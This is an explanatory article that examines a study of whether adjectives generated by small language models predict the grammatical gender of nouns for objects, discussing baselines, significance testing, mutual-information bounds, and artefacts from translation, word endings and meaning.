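A classifier that separates "uncle" from "aunt" may have learned an association with men and women, which is irrelevant to objects such as bridges. The appendix, which excludes such nouns, is therefore the better guide to how the method works for objects. Its average accuracy across the ten languages is almost the same as in the main results (62.2% against 62.3%), although Spanish drops from 63.3% to 55.3%. With fewer than 180 Spanish test nouns, that drop could be due to chance. All the examples of excluded nouns refer to people, so nouns for animals may have been kept, and the Czech ratings suggest that gender and meaning are more closely linked for animals than for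 objects.

### Newer models

Both models in the study are small and date from 2023, and Mihaylov and Shtedritski caution that larger or commercial models might behave differently. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a model from 2025 or 2026.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, discuss the 2024 result but don't replicate it. They write that its "high prediction accuracy" confirms that the representations of inanimate nouns contain noise from topics and from words that often occur together. But an average accuracy of 62% is hardly high, and the 2024 experiment did not separate such noise from an effect of gender. Their own work measures grammatical gender in the embeddings of Spanish and French nouns, so it is closer to a representation probe than to an output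 classifier.

*Beyond Content* (2025) tested whether grammatical gender affects models that generate images. In languages including German, Spanish and Russian, prompts with grammatically masculine or feminine words changed how often the images showed men or women, compared with gender-neutral prompts. The change usually matched the word's gender but sometimes went the other way. This is evidence that grammatical gender can affect a newer model's output, but generating pictures of people is very different from choosing adjectives for objects.

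Researchers have used output classifiers to test newer models for bias toward people. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Leininger and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3. The noun experiment would be easy to run on such models because each answer is only a short list of words.

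## How well did it predict, and is that better than chance?

With adjectives from Mistral-7B, the classifier correctly guessed the gender of 62.3% of the test nouns, averaged over the ten languages. With adjectives from Llama-2-7B, the average was 64.6%, but Mihaylov and Shtedritski give no breakdown by language for that model. They conclude from the Mistral results that the classifier "reliably does better than random" in every language.

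The table below gives those results. The noun counts are for the full lists, a tenth of which was used for testing. The last two columns are simple calculations from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Language | Masculine nouns | Feminine nouns | Accuracy | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Majority baseline (own arithmetic) | Balanced accuracy (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
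| Bulgarian | 839 | 575 | 68.4% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| Czech | 1,501 | 882 | 59.0% | 58.3% | 60.2% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| French | 996 | 1,767 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 56.3% |
| German | 952 | 1,089 | 60.0% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 53.4% | 61.1% |
| Greek | 670 | 587 | 69.0% | 62.7% | 77.6% | 53.3% | 70.2% |
| Hindi | 425 | 405 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| Italian | 2,219 | 700 | 68.2% | 73.0% | 54.3% | 76.0% | 63.7% |
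| Latvian | 522 | 701 | 62.6% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Portuguese | 1,119 | 647 | 62.0% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 896 | 862 | 63.3% | 59.6% | 68.0% | 51.0% | 63.8% |
| Average | | | 62.3% | 61.5% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 62.0% |

(The German counts add up to 2,041, ten more than the total in the paper.)

### Below the baseline, above chance

In Czech, French, Italian and Portuguese, the classifier is less accurate than the majority baseline, which ignores the adjectives and always guesses the more common gender. Across all ten languages, the classifier is more accurate than this baseline by an average of only about three percentage points. Yet its balanced accuracy is above 50% in every language and averages 62%.

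For Italian, the classifier gets more than half the nouns of each gender right, but it is less accurate overall than always answering "masculine". In a sample of 1,000 Italian nouns with the same proportions as the full list, 760 would be masculine and 240 feminine. At the reported rates, the classifier would get 555 of the masculine nouns and 130 of the feminine ones right, or 685 in all. Always answering "masculine" would get 760 right.

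The classifier's "feminine" labels do carry some information. It gave that label to 335 nouns, of which 130 (39%) are feminine and 205 are masculine, whereas 24% of the whole list is feminine. But most of the nouns it labels feminine are still masculine, so guessing "masculine" every time would be right more often than following the classifier.

Balanced accuracy measures the information and ignores the betting. Write *a* for the share of masculine nouns that the classifier calls masculine, and *b* for the share of feminine nouns that it also calls masculine. Then

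balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

In Italian, *a* is 73.0% and *b* is 45.7%, which gives 63.7%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) points out that a classifier can reach a high accuracy just by favouring the larger class. The Italian classifier seems instead to have lost accuracy by predicting the larger class, masculine, too rarely, probably because it learned from equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns. That suited the aim of finding out whether adjectives carry information about gender, but it makes plain accuracy the wrong number to compare with the majority baseline.

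The paper doesn't give the gender makeup of its test sets, so the baselines in the table assume the same mix as in the full noun lists. With an even split, every baseline would be 50%, and accuracy would equal balanced accuracy. The Italian test set clearly wasn't evenly split, since accuracy was 68.2% and balanced accuracy was 63.7%. In Portuguese, accuracy was only 1.4 points below the baseline, so a slightly different mix could put it above.

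The paper also reports the *F1 score*, which combines the share of feminine nouns that the classifier found with the share of nouns it called feminine that really were. Italian has the lowest F1 of the ten languages, at 0.46, and Hindi has 0.53. But F1 depends on how rare the class is. Flipping a coin for each noun would score about 0.32 in Italian and 0.49 in Hindi, so the classifier beat chance by about 0.14 in Italian and only 0.04 in Hindi.

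### How far luck could go

Balanced accuracy above 50% on one set of nouns could still be luck. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015, *Exceeding chance level by chance*) trained classifiers to tell apart two classes of random noise, so there was nothing to learn. With small samples, some still scored 70% or more. They wrote for neuroscientists, who often have only a few dozen recordings, but a tenth of a noun list is also a fairly small sample.

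Hindi has the smallest test set, with about 83 nouns. The standard deviation of a coin-flipper's score is 1/(2√83), or 5.5 percentage points, and 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 50%. Chance alone therefore spans roughly 39% to 61%, and the Hindi result of 54.3% is well inside that range. It amounts to about 45 correct nouns, when coin-flipping would average 41.5. The exact probability of getting at least *z* right out of *n* by flipping a coin is

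P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed over *i* from *z* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* nouns from *n*. For 45 out of 83 this comes to about one in four.

The range of 39% to 61% leaves out 2.5% of outcomes at each end. A researcher who cares only about scores above chance can put the whole 5% at the top, which lowers the threshold slightly. Combrisson and Jerbi give these lower thresholds as 58.7% for 80 items, 56.0% for 200 and 54.7% for 300. The Hindi score is still too low to pass.

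The other languages do better. When guesses are unrelated to gender, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy is at most about

¼ √(1/*m* + 1/*f*)

with *m* masculine and *f* feminine test nouns. The rarer gender matters most here. Italian has about 292 test nouns, but only 70 or so are feminine, so the standard deviation is 3.4 points instead of the 2.9 that an even split would give. Its balanced accuracy is still four standard deviations above 50%. Greek and Bulgarian are also more than four above, and Czech and Latvian about 2.7. French only just clears 1.96, and would fall short if the researchers had cut its test set to equal numbers of each gender.

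If there were no effect in any language, the chance of at least one of the ten scoring above its 95% range would be about 22%, but nine did. If the ten results were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be about 1.3 points, and the average of 62.0% would be nine standard deviations above chance. They aren't fully independent, because the lists cover largely the same things and one language model described them all. But even if chance variation moved all ten scores up or down together, the standard deviation would be about 4 points, and the average would still be three standard deviations above chance.

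The adjectives almost certainly carry some information about gender, but the average across languages can't show that they do in every language. A strong effect in a few languages would raise the average even if the adjectives carried no information in the rest. For Hindi specifically, the main results don't support the claim that the classifier "reliably" beats chance.

### Confidence intervals and repeated splits

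A *confidence interval* turns the same reasoning around. It starts from the score the classifier got and gives a range of plausible values for its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar nouns. For a score *a* on *n* items, the usual approximate 95% interval is

*a* ± 1.96 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

A method like this produces a range that contains the true value about 95% of the time. The range is 44% to 65% for Hindi and 61% to 77% for Greek, which has about 126 test nouns. The Hindi result is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect larger than the ten-language average, so it does not show that Hindi is an exception.

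It would also be a mistake to rank the languages. In the repeat without nouns for people, where Spanish did much worse, Hindi rose from 54.4% to 59.5% in balanced accuracy and overtook it. Leaving out people may have affected some languages more than others, but swings of this size are unsurprising with so few test nouns. (The gap between Mistral and Llama-2 is also small enough that it could easily be luck.)

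These intervals are a best case because they treat the classifier as fixed and the test nouns as independent draws. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, calculated that with 100 items and a true accuracy of 75%, sampling error alone would leave the measured accuracy within about 7 points of the true value 90% of the time. In brain-imaging data, where the items were related to each other and training added its own variation, the errors were at least 10 points in either direction.

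Some of this extra variation comes from the split between training and test nouns. A neural network also starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same nouns can give different scores. Repeating the split many times and averaging the scores reduces this variation considerably. Varoquaux recommends about 50 random splits, with a fifth of the data held back each time, but warns that repetition can't make up for too little data.

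Ten-fold cross-validation would have tested the classifier on 830 Hindi nouns instead of 83, and the range of scores expected by chance would have narrowed to roughly 47% to 53%. A score of 54.3% would then have been fairly good evidence of an effect.

Using the spread of the ten scores from such a procedure as the margin of error gives too small a margin, because the ten classifiers share most of their training data and their scores aren't independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, margins computed this way were at best about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

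Confidence intervals don't account for choices the researchers made during the study. To show how much such choices can matter, Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no method should have beaten 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard versions of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, the best version reached 71%, so anyone who tried several and reported the best would have claimed an effect that didn't exist. The noun study had far more data, and its choice of weighting formula is unlikely to account for all 12 points on average. But it could account for some of them, and in French it might determine whether there is a result at all.

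### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* measures what chance can do with the actual data and the actual classifier, without assuming that guesses behave like coin tosses. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe a version that tests whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. For the Spanish nouns, it would work like this:

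1. Keep every noun's adjectives as they are, but shuffle the genders among the nouns. "Masculine" and "feminine" are as common as before, and now have nothing to do with the adjectives.
2. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training nouns and measure its balanced accuracy on the shuffled test nouns.
3. Do this many times, say 999.
4. Count how many of the shuffled runs scored at least as well as the real one. Add one to this count and divide by 1,000.

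The result is the *p-value*, roughly the probability of a score this good if adjectives and gender were unrelated. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. As Combrisson and Jerbi explain, a real score that beats all 99 shuffled scores is significant at the 0.01 level, which is the smallest p-value that 99 shuffles can give.

A researcher could skip the retraining in step 2 by keeping the original classifier and shuffling only the test labels. This is much quicker, but *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that it tests only whether one particular trained classifier differs from chance. Retraining each time tests whether a classifier can learn anything from the data. If the researcher chose the weighting formula by comparing scores, the test should also repeat that choice in every shuffled run, so that it inflates the shuffled scores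 in the same way as the real one.

Accuracy that looks convincing can fail a permutation test, which compares it with the accuracy reached on shuffled labels. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022), which describes software for classifying series of measurements, includes a two-class example where three sets of features gave accuracies of 64%, 68% and 69%. After a correction for making several comparisons, all three had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

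Shuffling nouns one by one assumes that they are interchangeable. But lists of frequent German words may contain compounds, which take the gender of their last part. *Haustür* (front door) and *Autotür* (car door) are both feminine because *Tür* (door) is, and their adjectives will be similar. A classifier trained on one could get the other right by recognising doors, but shuffling would give the two words unrelated genders, so the shuffled comparison would lack that advantage. Shuffling whole groups of related items together fixes this. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) similarly permutes labels between "buckets" of data. Each group should also stay on one side of the split, as with the résumés.

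Mihaylov and Shtedritski report no confidence intervals, repeated splits, or permutation test or other test of significance. A permutation test would have taken very little extra computation. The slow part of the experiment was generating 50 lists of adjectives for each noun, and a permutation test can reuse those lists, shuffling the labels and retraining only the small classifier.

### From accuracy to bits

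Balanced accuracy of 62% is better than chance, but it is hard to tell from the percentage alone how much better. Mutual information measures the improvement on a scale from zero to one bit when there are two equally common genders.

The conversion uses *Fano's inequality*, a result from information theory that links errors to uncertainty. Suppose the classifier has made its guess and is wrong with probability *e*. The only thing left to find out is whether the guess is wrong, because with two genders the answer to that settles everything. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e* is

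H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

Before the guess there was 1 bit of uncertainty, and afterwards there is at most H(*e*). The guess must therefore have supplied at least the difference:

I(gender; guess) ≥ 1 − H(*e*)

At 62% accuracy, the error rate *e* is 0.38, and H(0.38) is 0.530 + 0.428 = 0.958 bits. The guess therefore carries at least 1 − 0.958 = 0.042 bits of information about the noun's gender, about one twenty-fourth of the total. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) caution in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that the better-known simplified form of the inequality is useless for two classes because it gives a negative number.

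For scores near 50%, the bound is about 2.9 times the square of the distance from chance, so doubling that distance roughly quadruples it. The bound is 0.12 bits for Greek, at 70.2% accuracy, and 0.005 bits for Hindi, at 54.4%. These figures assume that the measured accuracies are the true ones. The 95% interval for the average accuracy extends down to about 59.5%, even if the languages are treated as independent, and at that accuracy the bound falls to about 0.026 bits. Hindi's interval includes 50%, so its bound could be zero.

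Italian can be treated the same way despite its unequal classes. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) describes a common method that computes mutual information from the counts of right and wrong guesses. The gender of the 1,000 Italian nouns above is less uncertain to begin with, at 0.80 bits, because most of them are masculine. The method gives about 0.04 bits for these nouns, so a classifier that is less accurate than the majority baseline can still supply as much information as a typical one in the table.

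### Why this is only a lower bound

The adjectives contain at least 0.042 bits of information about the noun's gender. Before they reached the classifier, they were translated by a program and combined into a weighted sum of GloVe embeddings. Each step can lose information about the gender but can't add any, because neither the translation program nor GloVe was given the noun. This is the *data processing inequality*, which Scarlett and Cevher write in this setting as I(gender; guess) ≤ I(gender; adjectives).

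The classifier may also miss patterns that remain in its input. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) compared simple and more flexible classifiers on the same internal representations of a speech model. The simple ones always gave lower estimates of how much information the representations contained. A better classifier might get well above 62% from the same lists of adjectives.

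Even if 62% were the best that any classifier could do, it wouldn't pin down the amount of information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that accuracy and mutual information only set limits on each other. Imagine two language models whose adjectives both allow 62% accuracy at best:

- One model leans slightly for every noun, so that each list of adjectives makes one gender 62% likely. The adjectives carry 0.042 bits per noun.
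- The other model gives the gender away completely for 24 nouns in every 100, and its adjectives for the remaining 76 are useless. The classifier gets the 24 right, plus half of the 76 by luck, which again makes 62. The adjectives carry 0.24 bits per noun, nearly six times as much.

The same accuracy could result from a slight lean across the whole vocabulary or from a minority of nouns whose descriptions fully reveal their gender. We might expect the first if gender had a general effect on descriptions. The second would suggest a more particular cause, such as nouns for people or a few badly translated adjectives.

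The classifier's probabilities could distinguish the two models. Choi and colleagues recommend estimating the information from the cross-entropy, the quantity that training reduces, because it accounts for how confident each guess was. On balanced test nouns, the estimate is one minus the average cross-entropy in bits. A well-calibrated classifier would average 0.958 bits of cross-entropy for the first model and 0.76 for the second. An overconfident classifier would have a higher cross-entropy, which would make the estimate too low. Mihaylov and Shtedritski trained with cross-entropy but don't report its value on the test nouns.

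A small amount of information can produce a very small p-value if the test set is large, because the range of scores expected by chance narrows with the square root of the number of test items while the effect stays the same size. With 10,000 balanced test nouns, a score of 51% would fall just outside the 95% range for chance, though it corresponds to only about 0.0003 bits per noun. With 83 nouns, a classifier with a true accuracy of 58% would usually fail to reach significance. Because significance depends on the number of nouns as well as on how much information the adjectives carry, a p-value reported without the accuracy is little guide to the size of the effect.

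## Could the classifier be reading word endings and other traces of form?

Some of the information in the adjectives could come from lexical artefacts, most obviously endings like those of *bonito* and *bonita*. A researcher has to rule out these and several other kinds of artefact before treating the classifier's accuracy as evidence of an association.

Endings give the classifier more information in some languages than in others. Spanish adjectives such as *elegante* and *fuerte* have one form for both genders. German adjectives take gender endings only in front of a noun (*eine schöne Brücke*), so a bare list would normally contain *schön* whatever the noun's gender. The German balanced accuracy of 61.1% is close to the ten-language average, which suggests that agreement isn't the main explanation, at least in German. The scores also don't follow the amount of inflection very closely.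 Most adjectives change with gender in Greek and Bulgarian, which scored highest, but also in Czech and Latvian, which scored about as well as German.

### Translation as a control

Mihaylov and Shtedritski translated the adjectives into English and argued that the classifier then had "no way of inferring the gender of the noun from the grammatical form". Translation does remove the endings, but it can also turn a difference in ending into a difference in word. The online dictionary WordReference translates *guapo* as "good-looking, handsome" for a man and "beautiful, pretty" for a woman. If a translation program makes the same distinction, *guapo* and *guapa* become different English words, and the classifier can learn which goes with which gender.

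Some English adjectives are also strongly associated with one sex. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) lists "brunette", "blonde" and "lovely" as feminine and "suave" and "debonair" as masculine. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) tested translation out of English and found that the word "doctor" made a masculine form more likely, while adding "pretty" made a feminine form more likely. A program that has learned this link could also apply it in reverse, choosing "pretty" in response to a feminine ending.

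Words like *guapo* probably matter little for bridges and spoons. But Spanish has many adjectives whose feminine form is also an abstract noun. *Físico* means "physical", while *física* can mean "physical" or "physics". Similarly, *técnica* can mean "technical" or "technique", and *práctica* "practical" or "practice". Context usually makes the meaning clear in a sentence, but a list of single words has little context, so the program might translate the masculine form as an adjective and the feminine form as a noun.

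Nobody appears to have counted how often translation programs split pairs like these. The closest evidence is about speakers' gender. In *Personalized Machine Translation*, Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to tell whether a man or a woman had given a speech in the European Parliament. The classifiers used only function words (such as "the" and "also") and sequences of parts of speech. Each had 370 passages of about 1,000 words from each sex. Accuracy fell from 81.4% on the French originals to 77.6% after machine translation into English, and from 76.1% to 69.6% for German.

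Rabinovich and colleagues emphasise that translation weakens the gender signal, but most of it survived. The French classifier kept 88% of its margin over chance and the German one 75%. *Je* and *dire* were typical of men in the French speeches, as were "I" and "say" in the English translations. These results concern speaking style and come from an older kind of translation system, so we can't use them to estimate how often *guapa* becomes "pretty". They do show that a gender signal can survive translation.

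A small leak could be enough. Suppose the endings affect word choice in translation so slightly that each adjective indicates the right gender only 55% of the time. A classifier that took a majority vote among 20 such adjectives, tossing a coin for ties, would be right about 67% of the time if the adjectives were independent, compared with 62% in the study. The 67% is optimistic, because real adjectives aren't independent and a real classifier would have to learn which gender each one indicates. But a faint trace in many adjectives still seems a more plausible source of the result than a few strongly gendered pairs like "handsome" and "pretty", which would have to reveal the gender of about 24 nouns in every 100 to produce the same accuracy on their own.

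### Reducing words to dictionary forms

The alternative is to reduce each adjective to its dictionary form, or *lemma*, so that *guapo* and *guapa* both become *guapo*. Leininger and colleagues did this with their German résumés.

Software that reduces words to their dictionary forms (lemmas) can leave traces of gender. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, tried to remove gender from the text used to train word embeddings and describe several ways it leaked through. Their Italian software gave *dei* and *delle*, the masculine and feminine words for "of the", the separate lemmas *del* and *della*. For both *usato* and *usata* ("used"), it listed the verb *usare* and the adjective *usato* as possible lemmas. A program that always picked the verb for one and the adjective for the other would fully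 preserve the gender distinction.

A list of adjectives shouldn't contain articles, but it could easily contain words like *usato*. Gonen and colleagues dealt with such words by choosing a lemma at random each time, which improved their Italian results by 25%.

A researcher who needs English words can combine the two controls by reducing each adjective to its dictionary form before translating it. The translation program then receives *guapo* whether the noun is masculine or feminine. It may always produce "handsome", even for a house, but the error is the same for both genders, so the classifier can't use it to tell them apart. This order also prevents *física* from being translated as "physics". If the researcher translated first and then merged "handsome" with "pretty", the merge might erase a real distinction in the model's text.

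### How much gender is in the form

Three studies of word embeddings, published in 2019 and 2020, measured how much of a gender signal disappears when researchers remove gendered forms from the training text. All three examined embeddings of the nouns themselves, so they are closer to representation probes than to output classifiers.

Gonen and colleagues used 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. In Italian, pairs with the same gender had an average cosine similarity 0.057 higher than pairs with different genders. For the English translations of those pairs the difference was only 0.009, so meaning explains little of it. In German the difference was 0.076, against 0.043 in English. The researchers then retrained the embeddings on text with the gender removed from the surrounding words, and measured how much of the excess over English went away:

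| Change to the surrounding words | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with lemmas | 12.5% | 100% |
| Replace with lemmas, after correcting the software by hand | 68.75% | – |
| Put all words in one gender (best version) | 91.67% | 48.48% |

Form therefore accounts for nearly all of the excess in both languages. But a researcher who had tried only the standard Italian lemmas would have seen most of the effect remain, and might have concluded that gender affects what Italian nouns mean. Similarly, an output classifier that still works after a routine clean-up could be relying on traces of form that the clean-up missed.

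McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word embeddings on film and television subtitles, with about 2.6 to 2.9 million words per language. For each noun, they measured how much closer it was to words like "male" and "boy" than to words like "female" and "girl". They added up these differences for the masculine nouns and subtracted the total for the feminine ones. The result was 2.62 in German and 2.38 in Spanish. When they trained the embeddings on lemmas, the dictionary forms of words, the result fell below 0.2 in both languages. For comparison, the stereotype that links men with careers and women with families scored 0.61 in English.

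The Swedish results are less one-sided. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, trained a classifier to predict the gender of Swedish nouns, which are either common gender or neuter. With embeddings from ordinary Wikipedia text it reached 91.37%. Removing the articles from the text reduced this to 85.61%. With a corpus in which a program had cut the words down to their stems, it was 84.66%. (The paper is unclear about whether this corpus also lacked articles.)

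Veeman and Basirat conclude that a large part of the gender information comes from the link between nouns and articles. But always guessing the more common gender would score about 70%, so the classifier lost only about a third of its margin over that baseline. The rest of the margin could come from meaning, or from form they failed to remove. They used fastText, which builds a word's embedding partly from its letter sequences, so the noun's spelling was still partly available to the classifier even after stemming.

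They also tested ELMo, a language model whose higher layers add information from the surrounding sentence. Accuracy fell from 93.82% at the lowest layer to 91.24% at the highest, and they infer that the classifier used very little meaning. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) found the opposite trend in another model, mBERT, whose middle-to-upper layers gave more information about gender than its lower ones across seven languages. They take this as a sign that meaning matters too. Comparing layers gives only rough evidence, since no layer contains only form or only meaning.

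This evidence does not show that the 62% in the noun study comes from form, because that classifier received only English adjectives, not the noun or its article. Still, form is a strong signal when it is present, and an incomplete clean-up can leave a lot of it in the text.

Attempts to subtract gender from the embeddings have had mixed results. Xiao and Li estimated a single direction for grammatical gender in the embeddings of Spanish and French nouns, and report that removing it closed 96% to 99% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns in their main set-up. In an earlier, similar subtraction on Italian, Gonen and colleagues reduced each noun's score along the chosen direction to zero, but the similarities between nouns hardly changed, and only 16.67% of the excess went away. An output classifier could still use whatever remains. Subtraction could also remove the association that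 the researcher is trying to measure. In English embeddings, a real association between feminine nouns and feminine adjectives would appear along the direction that separates "handsome" from "pretty".

### Stray words in the lists

Translating the model's answers or reducing them to dictionary forms will not hide the gender if the model names it. The prompt in the noun study asked the model to "describe the word", not the thing, and "feminine" accurately describes the word *botella*. Deleting "masculine", "feminine", "male" and "female" from every list, along with grammatical terms such as "noun", solves this problem. The deletion may also remove a few real associations, since a model might call a skirt feminine because of who wears it. If the model also calls tables and spoons feminine, grammar is the more likely reason.

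Repeated nouns are harder to spot. If the lists for *Haustür* (front door) and *Autotür* (car door) both include *Tür*, the word "door" makes the two even easier for the classifier to match. In untranslated text, a repeated noun would be an even bigger clue, because its spelling often indicates its gender. Schröter and Basirat cite a 2021 study of Russian, French and German in which a noun's letters predicted its gender better than the contexts it appeared in. Comparing each entry with the noun will catch exact repetitions and most compounds. Keeping only words that a dictionary lists as adjectives will remove many of the other nouns, such as *vidrio* ("glass") in the Spanish prompt.

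The program that splits the model's answer into adjectives can also make mistakes. If the model describes a bridge with a sentence such as *sie ist stark* instead of a list, a translation program may produce "she is strong". For a masculine noun, *er ist stark* may become "he is strong". If the program then splits phrases into words, "she" and "he" end up among the adjectives. A model may also continue past its answer and write another question, which adds words about a different noun to the list. Cutting the output at the first line break and discarding entries of more than one word would prevent most of this. Mihaylov and Shtedritski don't describe how they handled such answers.

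(Descriptions of people contain the same kind of giveaway, in the form of names and words for the group itself, and researchers have to remove those too.)

### The examples in the prompt

The Spanish prompt mistakenly gives masculine adjectives to the feminine nouns *botella* and *piedra*, which may have helped by removing a clue to gender. If the model used masculine adjectives for every noun, the endings in its Spanish lists did not vary with the noun's gender, so no trace of them could carry over into the translation. If it copied the mistake only some of the time, some endings still varied with gender. Counting the masculine and feminine endings in the original lists would show which happened.

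In German and several other languages, the likelier problem is that the examples shown to the model pair "bottle", a feminine noun, with "elegant" and "stone", a masculine noun, with "sturdy". Deleting the twenty example adjectives from the lists and retraining the classifier is a quick check, but it isn't enough, because the examples could also lead the model to choose related words such as "delicate" and "robust".

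Generating new lists with the pairing reversed would be better. A German prompt could use *der Schleier* (veil, masculine) as the delicate object and *die Mauer* (wall, feminine) as the sturdy one. If the examples in the prompt created the pattern, a classifier trained on the original lists should do worse on the new ones, and its accuracy might fall below 50%. If it does about as well as before, the examples probably weren't responsible. The prompt could also leave out examples, though small models may then stop producing tidy lists.

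### Finding out how much accuracy survives

A researcher with the original lists can test for all of these artefacts with little computation, since only the prompt check requires new text from the model.

1. **Inspect the most predictive words.** Train a logistic regression on a bag of words and rank the words by weight, using only the training nouns. For each English word near the top, look up the original words behind it. If "pretty" comes mostly from *guapa* and "handsome" mostly from *guapo*, the difference is in the translation.

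2. **Delete the suspects and retrain.** Retraining matters because the classifier may switch to other words that carry the same clue. The researcher should then inspect the new top words and repeat the step if necessary. Deleting words also removes ordinary information, so the comparison should be with a classifier that has lost the same number of equally common words, chosen at random.

3. **Train a classifier on endings alone.** Replace every adjective in the original language with its last letter or two and discard the rest. If this classifier does no better than chance, the model probably wasn't making its adjectives agree, and translation had little to leak. A high score means only that the endings were there before translation.

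4. **Test the translation directly.** Write out each list twice, once with every adjective in the masculine and once with every adjective in the feminine, and translate both. Then train a classifier to tell which version an English list came from, keeping both versions of a list on the same side of the split. The two versions differ only in their endings, so any accuracy above chance measures how much gender passes through the translation program.

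5. **Repeat the main experiment on the cleaned lists.** Use dictionary forms, remove the stray words, and compare the new balanced accuracy with the old one on the same test nouns.

If accuracy fell from 62% to 60%, the artefacts would account for about two of the twelve points above chance, and the lower bound on the information would drop from 0.042 to 0.029 bits. Establishing a difference that small would take cross-validation or many repeated splits, because a single split has too few test nouns. In Spanish, with about 176, two points is three or four nouns. A fall to 51% would be much easier to detect, and would mean that the original result was mostly an artefact of form.

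## Is the classifier reading gender, or what the noun means?

Even if a researcher removed every clue to gender in the form of the words, the adjectives could still predict a noun's gender because they describe what the noun means. Like German nouns in *-heit*, Spanish nouns that end in *-ción*, such as *educación* (education) and *tradición* (tradition), are feminine and mostly name something abstract. Translating the adjectives into English removes their gender endings, but the adjectives can still show that a noun is abstract, so a classifier that could only tell abstract nouns from concrete ones would still beat chance.

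The imbalance needn't be large. Suppose 40% of feminine nouns and 16% of masculine nouns are abstract. A classifier that labels every abstract noun feminine and every other noun masculine gets 40% of the feminine nouns and 84% of the masculine nouns right. Its balanced accuracy is 62%, the same as the average in the noun study.

Abstractness is only one such pattern. In Spanish, many fruits are feminine and the trees that bear them are masculine, as with apples (*manzana*, *manzano*), cherries (*cereza*, *cerezo*) and oranges (*naranja*, *naranjo*). "Juicy" would therefore suggest a feminine noun and "leafy" a masculine one. A neural network can combine many such patterns to predict a noun's gender, even if the language model doesn't treat any object as male or female.

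Nouns for people are the most obvious case, since adjectives such as "brave" and "dedicated" suggest a person. They can't be the main explanation, because the average accuracy hardly changed when Mihaylov and Shtedritski left them out. But the study didn't control for the meaning of the remaining nouns.

### Does meaning predict gender?

A few examples don't show that meaning and gender are related across the vocabulary. In *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019), Williams, Blasi and colleagues tested this for inanimate nouns in 18 gendered languages. They couldn't measure a Spanish noun's meaning with Spanish word embeddings, because neighbouring words such as *el* and *la* leave traces of gender in those embeddings. Instead, they used the embedding of the noun's counterpart in a language without grammatical gender. They did this with English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin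 Chinese and Turkish, which gave 90 language pairs.

Their method, *canonical correlation analysis*, finds the weighted sum of an embedding's numbers that correlates most strongly with gender. They found the weights using three quarters of the nouns and measured the correlation on the rest. After a strict correction for 90 comparisons, 55 combinations showed a significant correlation.

The abstract reports a significant correlation in all 18 languages, but Slovak, Croatian and Ukrainian showed no significant correlation with any of the five genderless languages, so at most 15 languages had one. The researchers suspect that they had too few nouns in these cases. The Croatian tests used fewer than 500, compared with at least 2,500 for French.

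So the English word for a thing can carry some information about the gender of its name in Spanish or French, even though English nouns have no grammatical gender. The classifier in the noun study received English adjectives that describe the thing, and those could carry that information too.

### Gender and adjectives in ordinary text

The same five researchers then looked at the adjectives people use. For *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, they collected adjectives attached to inanimate nouns in Wikipedia articles in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They reduced the adjectives to dictionary forms and dropped the rare ones, where the software was most likely to make mistakes. Then they calculated the mutual information between gender *g* and adjective *a*:

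I(G; A) = Σ P(*g*, *a*) log₂ [P(*g*, *a*) / (P(*g*) P(*a*))]

The sum runs over every pair of a gender and an adjective. If an adjective is equally common with each gender, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so that adjective adds nothing.

The results ranged from 0.0225 bits in Polish to 0.0664 bits in Spanish. All six were significant when the researchers compared them with 10,000 random shuffles of the nouns' genders. As a check, they measured the information between a noun's gender and whether it was singular or plural, which should be unrelated. It was below 0.001 bits in every language and never significant. Nouns for people and animals gave higher values for adjectives, from 0.06 to 0.13 bits.

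(These figures look similar to the 0.042 bits calculated for the noun study, but they aren't comparable. They measure the information in one adjective from running text, whereas 0.042 bits is a lower bound on the information in a whole set of adjectives for one noun.)

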